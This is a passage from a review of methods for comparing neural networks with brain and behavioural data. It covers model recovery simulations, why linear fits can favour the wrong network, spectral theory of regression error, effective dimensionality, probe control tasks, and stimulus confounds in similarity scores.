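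The plateau is surprising, since the right W exists and there are millions of choices to learn it from. Part of the reason may be the small number of images. After the test and validation images are set aside, about 989 remain for training, and these form roughly 489,000 pairs. With 4.2 million triplets, each pair comes up about 26 times. By then the similarities among the training images are fairly well determined, and further choices about the same images add little information about how W should treat new ones. If this is right, adding images would help more than collecting more choices about the same ones.

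Some networks have more adjustable weights than others, but this can't be the main problem. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with only the top 500 principal components of each network, so that every W was 500 × 500, and recovery didn't improve. The number of weights could have mattered because 17 of the 20 networks have at least 1,024 units in the layer used, more than the number of training images. For these networks, some W can reproduce almost any similarity table for the training images, right or wrong.

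They also added ten networks, most of them trained to match images with text. With 30 candidates, recovery levelled off at about 70%. The winner had the same type of training objective as the generator (classification, learning from images alone, or matching images with text) only 73.7% of the time, and the same type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) 70.3% of the time, so it was not a reliable guide even to the generator's general type.

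These figures are worse than they look. Picking one of the 30 networks at random would match the generator's type of objective about 36% of the time and its type of architecture about 50% of the time. The method finds the exact network, and therefore the right type, in about 70% of simulations, so these cases must account for nearly all its successes at identifying the type. When it picks a wrong network, that network usually has a different type of architecture from the generator, and usually a different type of objective too, so researchers can't count on a wrong pick being similar to the true model.

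### The same network keeps winning

The errors were systematic, so repeating the experiment would not eliminate them. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, a convolutional network that learned to match photographs with captions, was repeatedly the best predictor of choices that other networks had generated. Removing it would not solve the problem, because four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data, so more than one competitor typically predicted their choices better than they did.

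Even with an overall recovery rate of nearly 80%, the probability that the winner is the true generator depends on which network wins. Suppose, as an invented example, that one network wins all 30 simulations in which it is the generator, and also 3 of the 30 simulations for each of ten other networks. If every network is equally likely to be the generator, a win by this network is correct only half the time. A win by a network that wins only on its own data would deserve much more confidence. Researchers therefore need to know which networks get confused with which, as well as the overall rate.

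CLIP ResNet-50 also has the highest accuracy on the real human choices, at 59.6%, just ahead of the vision transformer ViT-L/16 at 59.3%. This is weak evidence that people represent objects as CLIP ResNet-50 does, because it tends to have the highest accuracy even when another network generated the data. All the artificial choices were modelled on human ones, so CLIP ResNet-50 may well predict them accurately because it is close to human judgments. That would be a finding about which objects both the network and people treat as similar, but it wouldn't reveal which network's features had produced the choices.

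### What makes a network hard to recover

To find out why the wrong network wins, Avitan and Golan looked at how fitting changes a network's representational geometry, the pattern of distances between its responses to different images. They computed each network's table of distances before and after fitting to human choices. They defined the shift as one minus the correlation between the two tables, after correcting for the relationship between distances that involve the same image.

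Before fitting, the tables of different networks typically had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with each other. Fitting made them much more alike because it moved them all towards the geometry of human judgments. The size of this shift varied widely. It was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.21 for ViT-L/16, but 0.55 for EfficientNet B7 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-V2, two of the networks that the method often failed to recover.

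Avitan and Golan then ran a regression on 11,400 comparisons between a generator and a wrong candidate, all at the largest amount of data. The outcome was the generator's accuracy minus the candidate's, so a negative value means that the wrong network did better. They used five properties of each network as predictors, and three of the ten resulting coefficients were significant:

- **The candidate's shift.** Candidates that human data had moved further were easier for the generator to beat (standardized coefficient 0.495).
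- **The generator's shift.** Generators that human data had moved further were harder to recover, with an effect about half as large.
- **The generator's effective dimensionality after fitting.** This is roughly how many independent directions carry appreciable variance. Generators with more of them were harder to recover (−0.455).

The two shift effects make sense together because a generator such as Inception-ResNet-V2 has to change a lot to produce human-like choices. When it returns as a candidate, it starts from its original features and has to make the same large change again, using noisy data and under a penalty for moving away from those features. CLIP ResNet-50 starts much closer to where all the generators end up, so it can score better with a small adjustment than Inception-ResNet-V2 does with a large one, even when Inception-ResNet-V2 has the right features. The penalty probably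 contributes to this. Avitan and Golan found that their penalty and the ordinary one predict human choices equally accurately, but the two could still favour different networks.

The result for dimensionality is less secure. Fitting reduced the effective dimensionality of almost every network (from 47 to 16 for CLIP ResNet-50, for instance) but raised it from 138 to 218 for EfficientNet B7. When Avitan and Golan replaced effective dimensionality with an estimate based on distances between neighbouring images, it had no significant effect, while both shift effects remained. With only 20 networks, the regression also can't rule out that the shift effects are due to some other property that correlates with a large shift.

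### Accuracy against recovery

If fitting makes networks more alike, one remedy is to fit less. Avitan and Golan compared several levels of flexibility. With no fitting, W is the identity matrix. A diagonal W changes how much each unit counts but can't mix units. A narrow W mixes the units into a small number of new features, and a full W mixes them without restriction. The table gives accuracy on the real human choices for the 20 networks. Guessing would score 33.3%.

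| Fit | Weights for a layer of 1,024 units | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% and 53.7% |
| Diagonal W | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9% and 55.8% |
| Narrow W (30 features) | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2% and 59.4% |
| Full W | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7% and 59.6% |

As accuracy rises, the networks become harder to tell apart. Without fitting, ViT-L/16 leads the next network by about six percentage points. With a full W it has no lead, and the gap between the best and worst networks has shrunk by almost half. The order also changes. SimCLR, a network trained on images without labels, rises from 17th of 20 without fitting to fifth with a full W.

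When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery simulations at these levels, they found that more flexible fits predicted human choices better but recovered the generator less often. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose one of the most flexible fits, where recovery is worst. Going from a narrow to a full W seems especially hard to justify, since it multiplies the number of weights by 34 in a layer of this size and does not improve average accuracy.

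However, the simulations don't show that researchers should stop fitting. Avitan and Golan gave the generator and the candidates the same flexibility. Without fitting, the artificial choices came from an unmodified network that was also one of the candidates, so it isn't surprising that the method could find it. If people's judgments come from something like a network's features in different proportions, a comparison without fitting could strongly favor the wrong network, and this experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen. The trade-off may also be specific to the maps that Avitan and Golan tried, so it doesn't refute the argument in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that a trade-off isn't inevitable.

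### Other candidates and other data

The recovery rates are specific to this set of networks. Adding ten candidates lowered the rate by about ten percentage points, and a set of very different networks would presumably give a higher rate. Avitan and Golan expect misidentification to be common in other sets of similar size and worse in larger ones. Because every simulation included the true model among the candidates, they consider passing a recovery test necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy comparison.

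One alternative is to avoid fitting and choose the stimuli more carefully. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this for judgments of how different two faces look. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, using each network's distances between faces without fitted weights. In their recovery test, the generator and the matching candidate had different starting weights. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the generator's distances and counted a success if the best-matching layer across all the networks belonged to the correct network.

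For all three kinds of face images, pairs chosen to make the networks disagree gave better recovery than random pairs. Guo and colleagues also used the simulation to help decide which sets of faces to show people, so they had some idea how well their experiment could distinguish the networks before they ran it. But they did not match the simulated noise to human variability, so the results don't show how often the experiment would identify the right network with real participants.

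Comparison methods that fit no weights can also miss differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and pushed some of them to develop units that specialized in single digits. The two kinds of network differed in how their units were organized and in how well they recognized blurred images. Representational similarity analysis and CKA, which fit no weights, gave both kinds almost the same scores.

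These simulations don't measure how often a linear fit picks the wrong model of a brain area. Neural responses are continuous and there are many per image, whereas an odd-one-out choice is one of three answers. A recording may therefore contain much more information per image, but its noise is also more complicated. Avitan and Golan cite a 2023 study by Schütt and others that comes closer to the neural case. It used realistic brain scans and recordings of calcium activity, treated different brain areas as rival models, and recovered the right area with an unfitted form of representational similarity analysis. Telling brain areas apart is probably easier than telling apart networks that have all been fitted to the same area. A direct test would have to generate artificial recordings from fitted networks, with realistic noise levels and correlations between neurons. Avitan and Golan propose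 this as the next step.

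## Why a linear fit can succeed for the wrong model

Recovery tests show that a fitted linear map can favour the wrong network even when the right one is among the candidates. This happens partly because a linear fit is perfect whenever each target response is a weighted sum of the candidate's features. The set of all such sums is the span of the features. Very different features can have the same span, so a perfect fit does not determine which features the target has.

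### Four candidates for one target

Imagine an experiment with four photographs: a brown horse, a grey mouse, a grey truck and a brown key. Three patterns of response, with the numbers in that order, are enough to build a target and several candidates:

- y₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, high for animals and low for objects;
- y₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, high for large things and low for small ones;
- y₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, high for brown things and low for grey ones.

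Each pattern has length 1, and any two are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them image by image and adding up the results gives zero. The target has two neurons, with responses y₁ and y₂, and neither responds to colour. The table shows four candidates and how well each predicts the size neuron, y₂. R² is the share of the variance in a response that the prediction explains. Here it is calculated without noise, on the same four images used in the fit.

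| Candidate | Units | Weighted sum that gives y₂ | R² for y₂, no penalty | R² for y₂, ridge penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y₁ and y₂ | second unit | 1 | 0.9999 |
| B | y₁ and 0.1·y₂ | 10 × second unit | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | y₁, y₂ and 3·y₃ | second unit | 1 | 0.9999 |
| D | (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and (y₁ − y₂)/√2 | (first unit − second unit)/√2 | 1 | 0.9999 |

Without a penalty, all four candidates also get an R² of 1 for the animal neuron, y₁, although only A is a copy of the target. B hardly responds to size, most of C's activity concerns colour, and both of D's units mix size with the difference between animals and objects. The same thing happens in networks of any size. If M is an invertible matrix, unpenalized fits to activations X and XM give the same predictions, because the fit can undo M. Adding units can't lower R² either, because the fit can give them a weight of zero.

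With a ridge penalty, the fit depends on the size of each feature. B needs a weight of 10 to reproduce y₂, but with a penalty of 0.01 the fitted weight is 0.1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 5. The prediction is then half the correct size, and R² falls to 0.75. Pearson's r does not depend on the overall size of a prediction, so B's correlation with y₂ is still 1, and a benchmark that uses correlations would not show the difference. The correlation falls only for neurons that combine features. For a neuron with the response y₁ + y₂, B predicts about 0.99·y₁ + 0.5·y₂, which gives r = 0.95.

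Stricter rules for the fit expose some of these differences. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limits the fit to a few selected units per neuron, which generally made trained networks easier to distinguish from networks with random weights. If only one unit is allowed, D explains half the variance of each target neuron, while A, B and C still explain all of it. Mapping in both directions, as *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* recommends, exposes C instead, because no weighted sum of the target's neurons reproduces the colour unit.

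Whether D counts as a wrong model depends on the question. A later brain area that computes weighted sums could get the same information from D as from the target. But D would be a poor guide to what single neurons respond to.

### Fits with more features than images

Even a perfect fit to the training images may not be evidence for a model. C's three patterns and a constant can reproduce any four numbers, so C would fit a retinal neuron or random noise just as well as it fits the target.

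Suppose we train only on the horse and the mouse, and test on the truck and the key. Two training images don't determine C's three weights, so we use the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty approaches zero. A, B and D then predict the size neuron perfectly. C predicts −0.4 for the truck and 0.4 for the key, but the correct values are 0.5 and −0.5.

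C contains an exact copy of the target but gets the test images wrong because the horse and the mouse differ in colour exactly as they differ in size, so the training data can't separate y₂ from y₃. C's colour unit has three times the activity of its size unit, so a third of the weight has the same effect on the prediction. As a result, the fitted prediction is 0.1·y₂ + 0.9·y₃. D gets the test images right even though it contains neither of the target's neurons.

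Network layers are usually in C's position, since they can have around a million units and experiments use a few thousand images at most. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) applies a general formula for the expected error on such data. The formula starts from the Gram matrix XXᵀ, which contains the inner product of the candidate's responses to each pair of stimuli. In ridge regression, the candidate affects the predictions only through this matrix. A and D have the same Gram matrix, so ridge regression cannot distinguish them with any choice of penalty or training images.

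The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, vᵢ, are patterns across the stimuli, such as "high for animals and low for objects". The eigenvalues show how strongly the candidate expresses each pattern. They are 1 and 0.01 for B, and for C they are 9 for colour and 1 for each of the other two patterns. Let gᵢ be an eigenvalue divided by the total number of stimuli, p the number of training stimuli and λ the ridge penalty. The expected error, as a fraction of the target's summed squared responses, is

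E(p) = Σᵢ aᵢ · [κ/(p·gᵢ + κ)]² / (1 − γ)

with κ = λ + κ·Σᵢ gᵢ/(p·gᵢ + κ) and γ = Σᵢ p·gᵢ²/(p·gᵢ + κ)².

- **aᵢ** is the alignment, the share of the target's squared responses that lies along pattern vᵢ. For the target above, it is ½ for y₁, ½ for y₂ and 0 for y₃.
- **κ/(p·gᵢ + κ)** is the fraction of pattern vᵢ still missing from the prediction. If p·gᵢ is nine times κ, a tenth is missing, which leaves 1% of the squared error. If p·gᵢ is a ninth of κ, nine tenths are missing, which leaves 81%.
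- **κ** works like a total penalty. It includes the penalty that the researcher chose and a contribution from all the candidate's patterns together. When a candidate has more patterns than there are training stimuli, κ stays above zero even if the researcher sets no penalty.
- **1/(1 − γ)** multiplies the error in every pattern by the same amount. It is large when the fit depends heavily on which stimuli happened to be in the training set.

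The error is therefore low when the patterns that matter most in the target are also strong in the candidate. The formula contains no term for how the candidate computes its responses, so two networks with entirely different mechanisms can have the same error.

Canatar and colleagues compared the formula with actual regressions on macaque recordings, using 516 layers from 32 networks. They fitted each regression on 60% of the images with almost no regularization. For V4 and IT, with 3,200 images, the formula's predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in error between network layers. For V1 and V2, with 135 images, they accounted for 90%. The formula assumes that neural responses are free of noise, and it becomes less accurate when most of the images go into the training set, but for experiments of this kind it describes quite precisely what the score depends on.

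Rankings can therefore change with the amount of data. A candidate's weak patterns contribute almost nothing to its predictions until the training set is large. When Canatar and colleagues predicted IT from several layers of a ResNet18, one of the last layers had the lowest error with few training images and the highest with many. A leaderboard based on a larger experiment could have a different winner, even with the same animal and networks.

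### Equal errors in different places

Each term in the formula is the error in one pattern, and the score is the sum of these errors, so it doesn't show how the error is spread across patterns. For example, a candidate with an error of 0.1 in each of four patterns gets the same score, 0.4, as a candidate with an error of 0.4 in one pattern and none in the other three.

Canatar and colleagues describe this difference with two numbers, a radius and a dimension. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The dimension is the square of the total error divided by the sum of the squared errors. The total error therefore equals the radius times the square root of the dimension. The first candidate has a radius of 0.2 and a dimension of 4, and the second has a radius of 0.4 and a dimension of 1.

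Real networks with similar scores differed in this way. Adversarial training, for example, trains a network on images altered slightly to make it misclassify them. In V2, V4 and IT, this barely changed the total error but concentrated it in fewer patterns. Canatar and colleagues had expected networks with the same score to vary more. The fairly narrow range they found may mean that these networks have something in common.

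Canatar and colleagues also used the formula to ask why training improves predictions. A ResNet50 with random weights and a trained ResNet50 differ in their eigenvalues and in their alignment with the neural data. They combined the eigenvalues of one network with the alignment of the other and calculated the error each combination would have in predicting IT responses. The trained network's alignment gave low error with either set of eigenvalues, while its eigenvalues made little difference. So training helped mainly because the patterns in the network's activations came to match the patterns in IT.

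This supports the idea that a high score in IT reflects something the network and the brain share. They share a set of patterns across the tested images, but many mechanisms could produce those patterns. In V1, by contrast, training made only a small difference to the error, so a good V1 score is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

### Does a high-dimensional network simply score better?

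Some researchers suspect that networks score well mostly because they have many features for the linear fit to use. The usual measure of this is effective dimensionality, (Σgᵢ)²/Σgᵢ², which equals the number of patterns when all are equally strong and is lower when a few dominate. It is 2 for A and D, 1.02 for B and 1.46 for C. Although C has the most units, its strong response to colour gives it a lower effective dimensionality than A.

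Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, used 10,000 photographs to measure effective dimensionality in 568 layers, most of them from ResNets. Layers with higher effective dimensionality consistently predicted held-out responses in macaque IT better. This held within groups of untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks, and when they compared the same layer across networks with different training. They also found the relationship in human brain scans. The relationship was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in macaque V1.

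In simulations, a network with one dimension can predict a brain area only if that dimension happens to be the right one. A network with hundreds can predict part of almost any area, as long as its dimensions overlap somewhat with the brain's. In that situation, the theory implies that high-dimensional networks will score better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. A high score would then be weak evidence that a network has the right features. But in other simulations, how well the network's dimensions align with the brain's matters more, and the number of dimensions has little effect.

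Several findings count against a general rule:

- Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of the four areas.
- A preprint by Conwell and others found no correlation across trained networks with very different architectures.
- Kubilius and colleagues looked at the raw number of features and found no relationship with IT scores. In V4, having more than 1,000 features helped a little (r = 0.46).

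Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured dimensionality. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the image. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each filter's responses over all positions, so they measured the variety of features and ignored where they appeared. When Canatar and colleagues averaged in the same way, they also found a fairly strong relationship in IT, but the averaged activations generally predicted the neurons less well, which suggests that averaging discards information that matters. Elmoznino and Bonner still found a relationship without averaging, though a weaker one. They warn against comparing effective dimensionality across architectures, because components such as normalization layers can change it for reasons unrelated to learning. This would explain the result of Conwell and others, and it also means dimensionality can't explain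 the near-ties between convolutional networks and transformers.

Effective dimensionality therefore seems to predict scores reasonably well among similar convolutional networks, but not in general, because in Canatar's formula the error depends on alignment as well as on eigenvalues. Where the correlation does hold, the reason may be that rich features make any regression easier, or that they make a network a better model of vision. Elmoznino and Bonner favour the second explanation, partly because high-dimensional networks were also better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 examples each. They also found the correlation using RSA without fitted weights, so the flexibility of regression can't be the whole cause. But Avitan and Golan found that networks with a high effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover, which is a reason not to treat dimensionality as a mark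 of quality.

### The argument against maximizing the score

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, draw a broader conclusion. Their argument has five steps:

1. Neuroscientists have no agreed definition of a good model of the brain.
2. Instead of working one out, they adopted predictivity as a proxy and then overfitted to it.
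3. In at least one case, the most predictive models contradicted known properties of the circuit.
4. Empirical and mathematical results explain why: the regressions mostly reveal the biases of linear regression.
5. Selecting networks for predictivity therefore teaches researchers about regression more than about the brain.

They present this as an instance of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being useful once people start to optimize it.

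The case in step 3 concerns the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Its grid cells fire whenever an animal reaches any point of a triangular lattice covering the floor. These cells form separate modules, each with its own lattice spacing, which grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. In 2021, Nayebi and others trained recurrent networks to track position from velocity and used linear regression to predict recordings from mice. The best networks explained nearly as much of the variance in a mouse's responses as other mice did, which is the usual standard for a full explanation.

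Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks of this kind for *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells. Grid-like units appeared only when the networks were trained to produce outputs with a particular shape, a central peak with a surrounding dip. The width of that shape determined the spacing of the grid, and almost every network had only one module. When the training outputs varied in size and number of peaks, as real place cells do, the grid-like units disappeared even though the networks still tracked position well.

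Networks with nearly perfect scores had few grid cells and lacked the multiple modules that characterize the real circuit. The span argument suggests how this could happen. A grid cell's map of the arena is a pattern across locations, and a weighted sum of many other spatial patterns can approximate it. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete conjectured that networks with higher-dimensional maps scored better for this reason. They trained five architectures with five random seeds each and found that effective dimensionality rose with the published scores. But they called this correlation weak evidence, and could not check the original analysis because its code was not public.

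They also predicted that other researchers would find the same relationship elsewhere. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) cites Elmoznino and Bonner's results on macaque vision and a study of human hearing by Tuckute and others. In all three data sets, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective dimensionality. The prediction is impressive, but later disagreement about how to measure dimensionality weakens the support for step 4.

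### How far the argument goes

Sorscher and others, including Nayebi, replied to the 2022 study. They argued that an existing theory already explained when grid cells appear, and that the result was robust to the width of the training output. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that they had tested widths only from 11 to 13 centimetres. Over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres, grid-like units were still highly sensitive to the width, even in larger networks. This dispute is mainly about whether learning to navigate produces grid cells. Even if Sorscher and others are right, the mismatch between the score and the circuit would remain, because the researchers who developed the theory had noted that multiple modules don't emerge from it.

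Step 4 is the most vulnerable. Canatar's formula describes the biases of regression exactly, but it also includes alignment, which depends on the brain data and accounted for most of the advantage of trained networks in IT. If scores reflected only the biases of regression, it shouldn't matter so much whether a candidate's patterns match the brain's. Step 4 would be more defensible if it said that regression scores depend on both alignment and eigenvalues, and that neither determines the mechanism.

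Experiments that optimize the score directly support Step 5. Cueva and others (2024) adjusted artificial data to make them more similar to recordings from five experiments on monkeys. Linear regression and CKA gave high similarity scores even when the artificial data did not encode variables that the monkeys needed for the task. However, networks trained on real tasks may rarely get high scores without encoding those variables.

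*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports an experiment that gradually changed the weights of the top vision transformer on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard while keeping the network's function fixed. Its IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a change about as large as that from switching to a different architecture. On recording sites and images that were not used to guide the weight changes, the range was 0.039, still more than twice the standard deviation that Han and colleagues found across 15 networks in IT. A small lead on the leaderboard may therefore reflect which of many equivalent sets of weights a network happened to learn.

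A low predictivity score can still rule out a model if the data and the fit are adequate, because a model that can't predict neural responses at all is clearly missing something. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) would keep the score but proposes a stricter standard for similarity between a model's internal representations and the brain's. Schaeffer and colleagues don't always call for abandoning regression. Another version of their paper, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, describes the method as overused and asks for a more pluralistic approach.

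The right response also depends on what the model is for. A model that predicts responses to ordinary images is useful for that purpose whatever its mechanism. It may be less useful for designing images that drive neurons to a chosen level of activity. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that strong prediction doesn't guarantee such control.

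### Measuring what the probe contributes

Concept probes raise a similar difficulty, since a probe's success may come from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built the random-label test described earlier, called a control task, by assigning each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared.

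They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly. A small neural network predicted 97.3% and 92.8% correctly. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have done nearly as well by memorizing words. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a standard method for reducing overfitting, did not reliably help.

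Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may score higher because it makes individual words easier to recognize. Someone who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the first layer represents grammar better, just as someone who looked only at brain scores could pick the wrong network.

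Some papers criticize this use of random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective probe compared, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task, since a model's activations may also help with random labels. The right control also depends on the task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that random word labels are unsuitable for studying how language models count characters, because a probe couldn't do the task just by recognizing a word.

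Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when researchers insert them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than the second control, so position alone can't explain their success. On AUROC, a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the probes for LLaMA 3.1 8B beat this control by 0.284 on average, and those for Qwen 2.5 7B beat it by 0.263.

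Random labels are less helpful for checking brain scores. In Hewitt and Liang's test, the same words appear in the training and test data, so a probe can succeed by memorizing their labels. In a brain experiment, the test images are new, so if researchers shuffle the neural responses across images, every candidate model should score about zero, however flexible the fit. Shuffling would reveal a faulty procedure, but not how well a wrong model can predict real responses.

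A network with random weights is a better control because it has the same architecture and number of units but has not been trained. *Excess Separability* (2026) offers another option. It tests whether a language model has seen a set of benchmark questions before, and compares the probe with both a randomized control and the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions being compared. The equivalent for a brain score would be the best possible prediction from simple image properties, such as backgrounds. If a network predicts IT no better than those properties do, its score is no evidence that it recognizes objects as IT does.

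## High scores that come from the stimuli or from irrelevant features

Suppose researchers show a monkey photographs of boats and cars, with every boat on water and every car on a road. One neuron responds to the shape of a boat, whatever surrounds it. A candidate model can't recognize boats, but one of its units responds to the texture of water. On these photographs the unit and the neuron respond in the same pattern, so a linear fit predicts the neuron perfectly. Holding out some photographs doesn't help, because the held-out boats are on water too. To see the difference, the researchers would need a picture that shows a boat without water or water without a boat, such as a boat on a trailer.

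When two properties tend to occur together in the stimuli, a model that encodes one can predict a brain area that encodes the other. This is confounding, and it doesn't require a perfect association. For example, if half the photographs show boats, and water appears in 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the correlation between boats and water is 0.8. A model unit that encodes water then explains 64% of the variance in the responses of a neuron that encodes boats. The regression has only one useful feature and weights it correctly, so its biases don't explain the high score.

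### Swapping the backgrounds

*Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) reports a test of this kind on Brain-Score's IT data. The 3,200 images show objects from eight categories on random backgrounds, which are intended to make the score reflect the objects. Some images show the same object in the same standard pose on different backgrounds, so Malhotra and Bowers could run an experiment on existing recordings.

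They fitted the regression on all the images with non-standard poses and half of those with standard poses, which left 168 pairs of images for testing. In the control condition, the network received the image that the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, the network received the same object in the same pose on a different background, and they used the fitted map to predict the monkey's response to the original image. For the four networks they tested, the swap cut the explained variance by more than half.

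Much of the score therefore depends on something other than the object, which makes it a flawed measure of object recognition. This is weaker evidence that the networks are poor models of IT. If IT neurons respond to backgrounds, even a perfect copy of the monkey's IT would score lower in the swap condition, because it would be responding to the wrong background. Comparing the monkey's responses to the two images in each pair would show how large a drop to expect. Malhotra and Bowers also warn against trusting the score that remains after the swap, because the object keeps its surface texture and a network that relies on texture could still predict neurons that respond to shape.

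### Confounds in representational similarity analysis

RSA needs no fitted weights, but confounds can raise its scores too. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show this with two systems whose workings they know exactly. They represent each object as a point on a plane. One system computes the similarity of two points as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ controls how quickly similarity falls off. The other uses the cosine of the angle between the points as seen from the origin, regardless of how far from it they lie.

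With birds and bicycles as stimuli, points that were far apart also lay in different directions, so the two systems produced highly correlated tables. A researcher who saw only the RSA score could have concluded that the systems worked the same way. With dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle no longer corresponded, and the correlation was low. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". They report that both effects also occur in recordings from macaque and human cortex.

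They also argue that the usual image sets make mimic effects likely, because the categories form a hierarchy. Animals, for instance, differ from manufactured objects in shape, texture, colour and typical surroundings. A system that uses any one of these properties will tend to put the animals close together and far from the objects. If that division accounts for most of the variation in both tables, the RSA score will be high whichever property each system uses. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues later recommended RSA studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons, in the workshop paper *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024).

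### High scores without the task variables

A model can also score high by matching the largest patterns in the neural activity while missing smaller ones that matter more for the task. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account of the work by Cueva and others mentioned earlier. The researchers started with artificial data that was random noise and adjusted it to resemble a neural recording. As the similarity score rose, they measured how well a linear classifier could decode a task variable from the data. Depending on the experiment, this variable was the rule the monkey was following, the direction of its reach, or the kind of image it saw.

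In one experiment, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. Cloos, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report, in a shorter version of the study, that artificial data with a CKA score of 0.9 still encoded every task variable less well than the neurons did. Another measure, angular Procrustes, finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns two sets of activations and converts the remaining mismatch into a score. Data that scored 0.9 on this measure encoded the variables as well as the neurons did. In the longer version, data could also score near 1 without full task information when the measure was unpenalized linear regression without held-out data, or cross-validated ridge regression at some penalty settings.

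The mathematics explains why CKA is so permissive. Suppose a model matches a recording exactly, except that noise of equal variance replaces one principal component, k. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, then approximately

CKA = Σ λᵢ² (all components except k) / Σ λᵢ² (all components)

Angular Procrustes uses the same ratio without the squares. If b is that ratio, the score is 1 − (2/π)·arccos(b). For example, a recording might have only two components, with variances of 9 and 1, and the weaker one might carry the rule the monkey is following. If noise replaces the weaker component, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, even though all information about the rule is gone. In the same case, b is 0.9 and the angular Procrustes score is 0.71.

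Large components can come from activity that is the same in every condition, such as a general rise after the stimulus appears. Cloos and colleagues therefore compared each recording with a version that kept only each neuron's average time course, which removes all information about the stimulus and the choice. They also trained recurrent networks on the monkeys' tasks. Whether these networks resembled the recordings more than the baselines did depended on the similarity measure.

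What counts as a good score also varies between experiments. In one experiment with moving dots, an angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the artificial data to contain most of the task information in the recording. In a similar experiment by another team, the score had to exceed 0.8.

### What a language model's brain score consists of

Research on language has produced the most detailed breakdown of where a score comes from. In 2021, Schrimpf and others compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a transformer trained to predict the next word, did best, and in one data set it accounted for all the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting words also predicted the brain better, and the team took this as evidence that the human language system is predictive. Networks with random weights did surprisingly well, and the team took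 that as a sign that the transformer design is somewhat brain-like.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). In the main data set, people in a brain scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. Earlier studies had used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can do well just by predicting that a sentence's response will resemble its neighbour's.

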